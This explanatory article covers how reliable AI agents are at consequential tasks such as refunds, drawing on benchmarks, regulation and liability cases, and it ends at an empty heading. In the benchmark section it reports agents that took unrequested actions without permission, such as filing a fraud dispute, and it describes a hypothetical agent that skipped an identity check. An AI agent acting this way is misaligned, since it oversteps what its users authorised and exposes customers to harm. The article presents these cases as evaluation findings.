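# How reliable AI systems are for the consequential tasks they are given

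## What it means for an AI system to be reliable at a task

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently it does a given task correctly under the conditions in which it is used. Organisations now give AI systems tasks in which a mistake can lose money, data or legal standing, such as deciding refunds, changing bookings and altering live software. Someone has to judge beforehand whether the system is reliable enough. Engineers have long made the same judgement about aircraft, reactors and telephone exchanges, and most of the vocabulary for discussing reliability comes from engineering.

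*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a customer asks an airline's AI system whether order #12345 qualifies for a refund. Over five attempts, with the same question and the same policy, the system approves the refund three times and denies it twice. If the policy entitles the customer to the refund, the three approvals establish a capability, which is what a system can do at least some of the time, but they do not establish reliability. A real customer gets one attempt, and if these five are typical, it has about a two in five chance of ending in a wrongful denial.

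Expected reliability is the failure rate that people assume when they assign a task to a system, whether or not they state it. A manager who has watched one successful demonstration may well assume a rate near zero. Demonstrated reliability is the failure rate that the evidence supports at a stated level of confidence. Five attempts provide little evidence. If two of five independent attempts at a request fail, the true failure rate on that request could still be as high as about 81%, at 95% confidence.

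Repeatable answers would not show that the system is reliable either, since it could wrongly deny the refund all five times. Rabanser and colleagues still see practical value in consistency. If two systems each succeed 60% of the time, the one that always fails on the same requests is easier to manage than the one that fails at random, because its operator can find those requests and send them to staff.

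### Agents, demands and failures

The example in this section is an invented system, the refund agent, which handles 2,000 refund requests a day for an online retailer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting through software tools, not only by answering. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

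*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. In a refund case, the scaffold combines the customer's message, the refund policy, the account history and a list of available tools into one input for the model. It then interprets the model's output as an action, such as looking up the order. The tool returns a result, which the scaffold adds to the record, and the loop repeats until the agent pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a person.

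A demand is one complete request or job given to the system. For the refund agent, that is the whole case rather than a single message. The choice of unit changes the figures. An agent that writes five sound messages and then pays the wrong amount has handled five messages out of six well but failed the demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that the assessor must also define where a conversation begins and ends, what the system carries over from one conversation to the next, and how to count a case that the customer abandons.

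An ordinary failure is a wrong result that staff can correct at modest cost, such as a denied refund that the retailer pays after a complaint. A severe failure is costly or impossible to undo, such as a large payment to a stranger's account. The retailer will accept at most 1 ordinary failure in 100 requests and 1 severe failure in 100,000.

Whether the agent stays inside those limits depends partly on what customers send it. A system's operational profile describes the kinds of demand it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, express the overall failure probability as a sum over all kinds of demand, with each kind's share multiplied by its probability of failure. Suppose the refund agent makes an ordinary failure on 1 simple return in 200 but on 1 lost-parcel claim in 10. If 5% of requests are lost-parcel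 claims, the overall failure probability is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.98%, just inside the limit. If a bad month for deliveries raises the share of such claims to 15%, the failure probability rises to 1.9%, almost twice the limit, even though the software is the same.

### Why the same request can end differently

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which the next token decides a support agent's action: 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking the customer to clarify and 2% for denying the request. Two runs would take the same first action only about 47% of the time. Runs that differ then diverge further,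 because the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, and a different action brings back different information.

A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. In the toy case, halving it from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the probability of a lookup to 87% and the chance that two runs agree to about 76%. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most providers use 1.0 as the default. At zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable.

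In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, while doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can alter the order of addition. The scores the model computes for one user's request therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their order, and two runs of the same prompt then diverge from that token on.

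LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces the same effect in SGLang, a program for serving models, and describes how to fix it by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition. The fix makes the model run somewhat slower. It is also available mainly to those who run their own servers, since a retailer that rents a model from a provider usually cannot make the provider adopt it.

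Tools also cause variation, which no model setting can remove. The order database may show a parcel as in transit at 9:00 and delivered at 9:05. A lookup may time out, or the return deadline may pass between attempts. In such cases, a different decision may even be correct. To study the model's own variation, testers have to keep the tools' behavior constant, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* did with simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

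Much of this variation is harmless. Two approvals worded differently are still the same decision. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs need not be identical as long as they agree in the properties that matter to the process. For the refund agent, those would be the decision, the amount, the account that receives the money and the checks it runs.

### The classical definition and what it presupposes

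Software engineers define reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Lyu, in the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, allows units other than time. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014) lists some natural units, including transactions, telephone calls and queries. The natural unit for the refund agent is the request. If each request fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1 request in 100,000 fails severely, the agent has a 98% chance of handling a day's 2,000 requests without a severe failure, and a 55% chance of doing so for thirty days.

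Figures like these depend on a clear notion of failure, a known operational profile and a system that stays the same within known operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are doubtful for agents.

In Lyu's account, a program fails when the user perceives that it no longer delivers the expected service. This definition works poorly for refunds, because a customer who receives money in error has little reason to complain. An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. Rabanser and colleagues imagine one that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine and no harm follows, but the next person to quote that reference may be a thief. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count unauthorised actions and other unacceptable steps as failures,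 whatever the outcome. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. This second rule needs a limit, because otherwise an agent could achieve a perfect record by referring every case.

Even with a written definition of failure, a person or an automated system has to apply it to each case. Zhao separates the failure itself from the judgement that a failure occurred, because human reviewers disagree with one another and AI judges have their own biases. Changing the reviewer can therefore change the measured failure rate even when the agent stays the same.

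The operational profile is hard to estimate because people put requests to an agent in ordinary language. Unlike a conventional refund form with fixed fields, the refund agent receives complaints in several languages, with photographs, digressions and two orders mixed up in one message. It may also respond differently to two wordings of the same request. Past records help with common kinds of request but are less useful for rare ones, which may be where the severe failures occur. The mix of requests can also change in response to the agent's behavior. If customers discover that a certain story gets a refund, the retailer should expect to hear it more often.

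A system can lose stability without anyone noticing. Software does not wear out, as Lyu observes, but its reliability can fall after an abrupt change in use or a bad modification. The refund agent depends on a model that another company runs, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model with a new version without changing its name. The retailer's staff also edit the agent's instructions, policy documents and tools. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as valid only for the exact configuration that produced it, so after any such change staff must retest whatever it affects.

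An agent's results can vary from run to run without the agent being unstable, just as a coin lands differently from toss to toss but has a fixed probability of heads. The variation does change what an assessor is uncertain about. Zhao notes that in a conventional program that starts from a fixed state, each exact input either triggers a failure or does not, so the assessor is unsure only which inputs trigger failures and how often they will arrive. With an agent, a single request, such as the one for order #12345, has its own failure probability, perhaps 0.4. A tester therefore has to draw a fair sample of requests and run each one more than once.

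Specialists disagree about how much of the classical definition still applies. Rabanser and colleagues hold that it can't yet be applied to agents because it requires a fixed mix of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure. They propose a set of behavioural measures to use in the meantime. Zhao replies that the meaning of reliability can stay the same and only the modelling becomes harder. Much of the disagreement depends on how broad the task is. The refund agent's owner can define failure, count the kinds of request in the records and keep to one version of the model where the provider allows it. Nobody can list the possible requests to a general assistant that runs any errand on any website, so there is no definite population of requests over which to define a failure probability.

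Published test scores do not fill that gap. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the share that a system completes. Pan and colleagues treat average benchmark accuracy only as a measure of capability, but Zhao would accept benchmark results as evidence of reliability if someone can show that the test tasks match the intended use.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

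How low an agent's failure rate must be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. An assisting agent proposes an action for a person to review, while an autonomous agent takes the action itself, such as issuing a refund. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to this review, since a programmer can discard a bad suggestion. They suggest that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

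The refund agent's figures support them. At 90% it gets 200 of the day's 2,000 requests wrong, and if it acts alone, all 200 errors reach customers, ten times the limit for ordinary failures. If clerks check every proposal against the order record and catch nine in ten of the wrong ones, 20 errors a day get through, which is 1 in 100 requests and exactly at the limit. This saves labour only if checking a proposal takes less time than deciding the case from scratch. The word "unpredictably" matters here too, because if clerks knew which kinds of request the agent gets wrong, they could check only those.

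The limit on severe failures is much harder for the clerks to meet. If 1 proposal in 1,000 would cause a severe failure, they must stop 99 out of every 100 of these to bring the rate down to 1 in 100,000. They would see about two such proposals a day, among some two thousand others that mostly look much the same. Accuracy figures for the agent cannot show whether the clerks catch enough of them, so any claim about the assisted arrangement must also rest on tests of the clerks.

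## Deciding how reliable the task needs the system to be

The refund agent's limits, 1 ordinary failure in 100 requests and 1 severe failure in 100,000, reflect how much harm the retailer will accept. Tests can show whether the agent stays within these limits, but the retailer has to choose them. To do so, it lists the ways a refund can go wrong and rates each by how much it costs, whether staff can undo it and who bears the loss. It then multiplies possible failure rates by the number of requests to estimate how many failures to expect, sets a tolerated rate for each class of failure, and compares those rates with the error rates of the people who do the work now.

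### Rating the failures and counting them

Complaint files, loss records and the clerks themselves are the obvious sources for the list. The retailer's might begin as follows, with invented amounts.

| What goes wrong | Typical cost | Can staff undo it? | Who bears it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent denies a valid refund | $15 in staff time and goodwill | Yes, if the customer complains | The customer, until staff correct it | Ordinary |
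| The agent pays slightly too much or too little | $15 | Yes | Retailer or customer | Ordinary |
| The agent sends a large payment to a stranger's account | $5,000 | Rarely | Mostly the retailer | Severe |
| The agent gives a stranger a customer's bank details | Hard to price | No | The customer | Severe |

A retailer that counted only its own money would record a wrongful denial as a saving, so the list has to include who bears each cost. The retailer also has to check a sample of denials itself, because some customers never complain about a wrongful denial.

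Whether staff can undo an AI system's failure often depends on the setup around the system. They can cancel $2,000 of store credit issued by mistake, but they may never recover $2,000 sent to a thief's bank account. If an agent that alters live software deletes a database, a recent backup may make the failure ordinary rather than severe.

At 2,000 requests a day, a limit of 1 in 100 allows 20 ordinary failures a day, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows one severe failure every 50 days, or about seven a year. Managers can judge these counts more easily than the rates. If one clerk can correct about 20 cases a day, the retailer has enough staff to handle the ordinary failures. Seven wrong payments of $5,000 come to $35,000 a year, which this retailer can afford. A company with 200,000 requests a day would have two severe failures a day at the same rate, and would probably want a stricter limit.

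An overall limit can also hide poor treatment of a small group. In the earlier example, the agent met the ordinary limit with a failure rate of 0.98%, even though it got 1 in 10 lost-parcel claims wrong. If the retailer finds that unacceptable, it needs a separate limit for those claims.

### Why one accuracy figure cannot express both limits

Suppose the retailer is choosing between two agents. The first is 99% accurate and makes 20 errors a day, all of them ordinary. The second is 99.5% accurate and makes 10 errors a day, but one of them is severe. Although the second agent is more accurate, its severe failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times the limit.

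No single accuracy requirement suits both severe and ordinary failures. An overall requirement of 99.999% would keep severe failures within their limit, but it would allow only one failure of any kind every 50 days. That is a thousand times stricter than the retailer needs for ordinary failures, and it could rule out every agent on the market. A requirement of 99% would allow 20 failures a day, all of which could be severe.

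Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which comes from Rabanser and colleagues' group, makes the same objection to standard accuracy measures. The researchers had also checked full records of agents' work on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, for violations of rules such as charging the correct amount. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which final accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

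### The error rate of the people doing the work now

The usual comparison is with the existing staff's measured error rate. Suppose reviewers at the retailer decide 2,000 past requests without seeing the clerks' decisions, and conclude that the clerks got 30 wrong, or 1.5%. Loss records for the past two years show 15 severe failures among 1.46 million requests, about 1 in 97,000. The agent's ordinary limit is then somewhat stricter than the clerks' error rate, and its severe limit is about the same as their recorded rate of severe failures. The clerks' true rate of severe failures may be higher, because the loss records include only the failures that someone noticed.

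The comparison is fair only if the agent and the clerks handle the same mix of requests and the reviewers apply the same definition of failure to both. If the agent will handle only simple returns, the relevant figure is the clerks' error rate on those. If a supervisor approves every large payment today, the fair comparison is with the clerks and the supervisor together.

Many organisations have never measured their staff's errors, but generic estimates exist, mostly from engineers who study accidents. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, a method from the 1980s for assessing industrial plants, assigns a nominal error probability of 0.02 to a routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill. A 1% limit for refunds looks reasonable next to that figure, but the figure is for plant operators. A few days of reviewing the retailer's own files would give better evidence.

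A good argument for requiring an agent to be more reliable than the staff it replaces is that clerks make different mistakes from one another, while an agent can repeat the same mistake on every request. If one of twenty clerks misreads a new returns policy, about 100 requests a day are at risk until someone notices, but if the agent misreads it, all 2,000 are. The agent's worst days can therefore be much worse than the clerks', even if their average error rates are the same. The argument for accepting equal or even slightly lower reliability is that an agent may answer in seconds and cost much less, and some customers would gladly accept a few more errors in return. But the customers who receive the extra errors may not be the ones who benefit from the speed.

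### Expected loss, and where it misleads

To compare different kinds of failure in one unit, the retailer can calculate the expected loss, which is the failure rate times the volume times the cost of each failure, added up over all classes. An agent exactly at its limits would cost:

- ordinary failures: 0.01 × 2,000 × $15 = $300 a day
- severe failures: 0.00001 × 2,000 × $5,000 = $100 a day

The agent's errors would cost $400 a day in total, or $146,000 a year. At the same prices, the clerks' errors cost about $553 a day, so the agent would save roughly $150 a day on errors, before counting any difference in wages or software fees. By the same calculation, an extra check that prevented half of the severe failures would save $50 a day, so the retailer could justify spending up to that much on it.

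If the calculation is used alone, however, a fall in ordinary failures can offset a rise in severe ones. Halving the agent's ordinary failures would save $150 a day, exactly enough to offset a rise in severe failures from 1 in 100,000 to 2.5 in 100,000, or one every 20 days. The total cost would stay the same, but more customers would suffer irreversible harm. Setting a separate limit for each class of failure prevents this trade-off.

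The calculation is weakest for rare and very large losses, because a company may not survive one even if the average loss is low. Suppose a flaw could lead the agent to expose every customer's bank details, at a cost of $5 million, and someone estimates the chance at 1 in 100 million requests. The expected loss is $100 a day, the same as for the wrong payments. But the wrong payments cost a fairly steady sum each year, whereas the exposure has about a 4% chance of happening within five years and could bankrupt the retailer.

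The estimate is also close to a guess. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is $1,000 a day, more than all the other failures combined, and no test of practical size could distinguish the two rates. For losses like this, it makes more sense to remove the possibility than to set a tolerated rate, for example by giving the agent no access to stored bank details, so that it cannot disclose them.

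### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

Aviation and industrial engineering have long set limits on how likely a failure may be, with separate limits for different consequences. For large airliners, American and European guidance allows a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins, 1 in 10 million for one that could seriously injure or kill a few people on board, and 1 in a billion for one that could destroy the aircraft.

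IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the lowest level allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100. The highest allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The lowest level allows between 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and 1 in a million hours, and the highest allows between 1 in 100 million hours and 1 in a billion.

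A supplier's safety figure is of little use without its unit, as the refund agent's limit on severe failures shows. The agent handles about 83 requests an hour, so a limit of 1 severe failure in 100,000 requests permits one roughly every 1,200 hours. That is more than 80 times as often as the loosest hourly level allows, although 1 in 100,000 looks as strict as the top level for an emergency shutdown. A limit that suits $5,000 losses would be far too lax for a machine that could kill someone.

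These targets are enforceable because someone can withhold permission. An airliner cannot lawfully enter service until the regulator certifies its design, which requires the manufacturer to submit a safety analysis of each serious failure. IEC 61508 is voluntary, but regulators, customers and insurers can require it, and independent assessors examine the evidence. If a retailer sets its own limit for refunds, no outsider checks that limit, so the retailer has to give someone inside the company the authority to stop a launch.

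The aviation figures apply less directly to software than they seem to. Engineers show that an aircraft meets the strictest target by combining the measured failure rates of components with an analysis of backups and shared causes of failure, not by flying it for a billion hours. Instead of setting a failure probability for software, the aviation standard DO-178C requires more rigorous development and checking, including tests that trace back to written requirements, as the consequences of an error become worse. Nobody writes a language model's behavior line by line from a specification, so much of that evidence has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

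Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) nevertheless recommends adapting such standards, with thresholds that depend on the use. It suggests that agents acting alone in critical infrastructure will probably need reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. It also recommends higher standards for customer-service agents that handle money than for internal research assistants, but gives no number.

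### Who answers for an error

An organisation cannot assume that its AI system, or the system's supplier, will bear the blame for a mistake. Lawyers and researchers often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but received no refund.

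Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

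Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so an error alone would not have been enough. Princeton's researchers therefore read the case too broadly when they cite it as having established that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. The tribunal is also not a court, and other judges are free to decide differently, as Business Law Today notes. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. A company with a written tolerance and test results would at least have evidence of care, although the decision does not indicate how much would be enough.

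For many refunds, how carefully the retailer tested its agent will not affect what it owes. If the terms of sale entitle a customer to the money, the retailer owes it even if the agent refused the refund.

Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The applicant argued that Workday had acted on the employers' behalf, as their legal agent. The judge did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred. The ruling gives suppliers a reason to care about errors, but it does not relieve the companies that use their software of responsibility.

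### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics it used to measure accuracy. The article sets no minimum figure and does not require separate rates for ordinary and severe failures. A buyer can see the accuracy the provider claims, but still has to decide whether it is enough for the task.

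These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The regulation cites delays in technical standards as one reason. Systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Retail refunds are not on the list, so Article 15 would not cover the refund agent, although it would cover a system that assesses whether the same customers qualify for credit.

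In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a voluntary approach. In January 2026 it published a draft, AI 800-2, on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the guidance is for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including at companies that deploy them. Under the draft, as Smith (2026) summarises it in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results, and state whether a benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy. They should also report the uncertainty in each score and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested.

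The draft helps a retailer judge the evidence for an agent, but the retailer still has to decide how much failure it will tolerate. The Princeton researchers criticised the draft's focus on capability and asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. They also wanted evaluators to report worst outcomes and the severity of failures alongside averages.

A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more relevant to the retailer's problem. It describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. In NIST's outline for a proposed testing standard, practitioners likewise define their objectives first, derive requirements from them, and then choose the tests.

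### How the decision goes wrong

Many teams start a trial without first deciding how reliable the system needs to be. Suppose the refund agent gets 96% of requests right in a pilot. The product manager is impressed, but the head of customer service works out that this means 80 wrong decisions a day. Because they didn't set an error limit before the trial, they have no agreed way to decide whether 96% is good enough, and the team that has already spent months on the agent is likely to accept it.

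Another mistake is to copy the tolerance from a supplier's benchmark score, which reflects how the product performed on tasks the supplier chose and has no connection with what a failure costs the retailer. If the supplier advertises 98% on a set of customer-service tasks and the retailer writes 98% into the contract, the retailer has agreed to 40 failures a day, twice what it can handle, and has set no limit on severe ones. The benchmark may also include few or no lost-parcel claims. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warns that a passing score can give an organisation the wrong kind of confidence.

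Some organisations demand that the agent make no mistakes. No finite number of tests can show that a failure rate is zero, so the demand either blocks the agent for good or becomes a rule that everyone ignores. It also keeps the organisation from comparing the agent with the existing process. If the retailer rejects an agent that makes 20 ordinary errors a day and keeps clerks who make 30, its customers receive ten more wrong decisions every day. Requiring zero errors is sensible only for actions that the surrounding software can block, such as a payment above a fixed amount.

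## Testing whether the system succeeds every time

The retailer has set its limits and now needs evidence that the refund agent can meet them. The agent may decide the same request differently each time, so the tester has to run each request many times and check what the agent did to the records after every run.

### Building a realistic test

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test built largely at Microsoft. It is a good model for a retailer. Its 507 tasks come from five kinds of business: online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and staff support at a consulting firm. Each task combines a starting database, a written policy, a set of tools, a simulated customer and automatic checks.

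The database holds invented records that fit together as real ones would. In the retail tasks, a customer's order is linked to its payment, its shipment and any earlier complaint, and any of these can change what the agent should do. The retail policy is 945 words long, and the hotel policy is almost four times that length. The retail agent has 33 tools, 17 that only read records and 16 that change them. The tools can carry out actions that the policy forbids, so the agent has to apply the policy itself.

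A second language model plays the customer. Its opening message is fixed, and it has a private list of facts, such as an email address, that it may reveal only if the agent asks for them. Its instructions forbid it to invent order numbers or change its goal, and it can send at most ten further messages. It cannot access the tools or the checks.

The simulated customer sometimes breaks these rules. Li and colleagues had two AI models review 19,390 of its messages, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers checked a sample of those flags and upheld only about half, so the true rate may be lower. Still, a simulated customer that makes up a fact can cause a sound agent to fail, so a retailer should read some of the conversations before blaming the agent. The simulation is also too easy in one way, because real customers misremember details, change their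 minds and lose patience.

When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. Suppose a customer returns a $40 kettle from an order that also included a toaster. The correct final records might show one refund of $40, the kettle as returned and the toaster as sold. An agent fails if it promises the refund but never issues it, or if it refunds the kettle but also cancels the toaster purchase. The comparison covers the whole database, so it catches unwanted side effects as well as missing actions. The agent can look things up in any order and correct its own mistakes, as long as the final records are right.

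Every attempt needs a fresh copy of the database. Otherwise, the second attempt at the kettle request would start with the refund already paid, and the agent would be right to refuse another.

Checking records leaves some gaps. Only 30 of the 507 tasks also check what the agent tells the customer, for example whether it reveals confidential information about a hotel. In the other 477, an agent could issue the right refund, tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass. Li and colleagues also left out cases with more than one defensible outcome, which are common in complaints work. Each run is graded only as a pass or a fail, so a support ticket with the wrong status counts the same as a payment to the wrong person. A retailer with separate limits for ordinary and severe failures would have to classify each failed run itself.

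### Counting successes over repeated attempts

Suppose a tester runs a task n times and the agent succeeds c times. Testers use three measures to summarise the result:

- pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt: c/n
- pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and is zero if there are fewer than k runs to choose from. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

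The formulas count groups of runs. For order #12345, the agent succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs make ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10, or 0.30. One pair contains two failures and the other nine have at least one success, so pass@2 is 9/10, or 0.90.

Squaring the success rate is a quicker way to estimate pass^2, and gives 0.36 for a success rate of 0.6. This method's estimates are too high on average because squaring in effect lets the same successful run count twice. Counting pairs gives an unbiased estimate, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole test would equal the true value.

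With two more requests, the refund agent's results might look like this:

| Request | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple return | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Order #12345 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Lost parcel | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Pass@k suits work in which someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest. It became popular in 2021 for evaluating models that write code, where automatic tests can identify the one program in ten that works. The retailer can't pay a refund several ways and keep the best one. For refunds, pass^k is closer to what matters because the same kind of request keeps coming in.

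The choice of k is arbitrary, and a larger k gives an equal or lower score. If every request had the same 99% chance of success, which just meets the retailer's limit for ordinary failures, pass^20 would be 82%. One supplier's pass^4 is therefore not comparable with another's pass^20. Calculating pass^k also requires at least k runs. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard lists a single run for each agent, so it can't show whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. The researchers have stopped updating it while they work on measuring reliability.

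### τ-bench and its successors

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks in which Princeton's researchers found many wrong charges and refunds. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released the benchmark in June 2024. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

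A later version added telephone support, where the customer also has to act, for instance by changing a phone setting. Sierra has also corrected many of the older tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that some are still impossible to solve. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the strongest models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telephone tasks on the first attempt.

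Sierra added harder tasks in March 2026, set in a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents. A typical task requires information from about 19 of them and nine or ten tool calls. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, had a pass@1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Newer models have higher average scores, such as Qwen3.8 Max's 51.3% in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, but that figure does not measure repeated success. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* notes that some models with lower scores were much more consistent from one trial to the next.

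Many of the banking failures came from agents doing too much. Sierra describes agents that took the correct action and then took another without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a replacement card. A test that checked only for the expected action would have passed these agents.

Sierra's newest test, released in September 2026, measures whether an AI system can build a customer-service agent from a company's scattered records. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) report that agents built by Claude Opus 5, the AI system that did best on this test, passed 23.9% of simulated conversations. Reference agents designed by human experts passed 82.2%, so even these failed with more than one simulated customer in six. In *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, Sierra explains the new focus by calling reliable customer service by a model "table stakes now", which these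 figures make hard to accept.

### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

Thinkingbox measures repeated success more thoroughly than Sierra's published pass^4 scores do. Li and colleagues tested 18 models and ran each one 20 times on each of the 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed |
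|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

A buyer who looked only at pass@20 would choose Kimi-K3, which completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 68 of them every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed about 90% of the tasks at least once but less than 8% every time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Opus 5 completed nearly twice as many tasks every time.

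Counts of tasks passed 20 times out of 20 are a safer basis for comparing models than the published pass^20 figures, which appear to mix two methods. Li and colleagues chose to raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with even one failure and so separates weak models poorly. With their method, a task with 19 successes in 20 runs adds 0.36 of a task to the total. Kimi-K3's published figure is therefore 17.60%, although it passed all 20 runs on only 68 of 507 tasks, or 13.4%. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly 241 out of 507, so it already appears to be the share of tasks passed every time.

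Results also depend heavily on the kind of business. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of attempts at the retail tasks but only 50% at the hotel tasks, where GPT-5.4 reached 68%. Kimi-K3 had the highest average in retail, at 82%, but averaged only 41% in the bank's IT support. A retailer would learn more from the results on the 98 retail tasks than from the overall ranking.

These differences would have been hard to predict from familiar coding tests. Eight of the models scored between 91% and 95% on a single attempt at HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems. The same eight scored between 19% and 67% on Thinkingbox.

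These percentages don't predict how often a live refund agent would fail. Li and colleagues wrote the tasks from patterns in confidential business cases and do not claim that the mix is typical of office work. They also ran the models in only one scaffold and, where the setting was available, at medium reasoning effort, which limits how long a model works on a problem before it acts. A retailer with simpler requests and better tools might see far fewer failures, and it can find out by building the same kind of test from its own records. Running 100 past requests 20 times each would take 2,000 runs, as many as the agent handles in a day.

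### Concentrated and scattered failures

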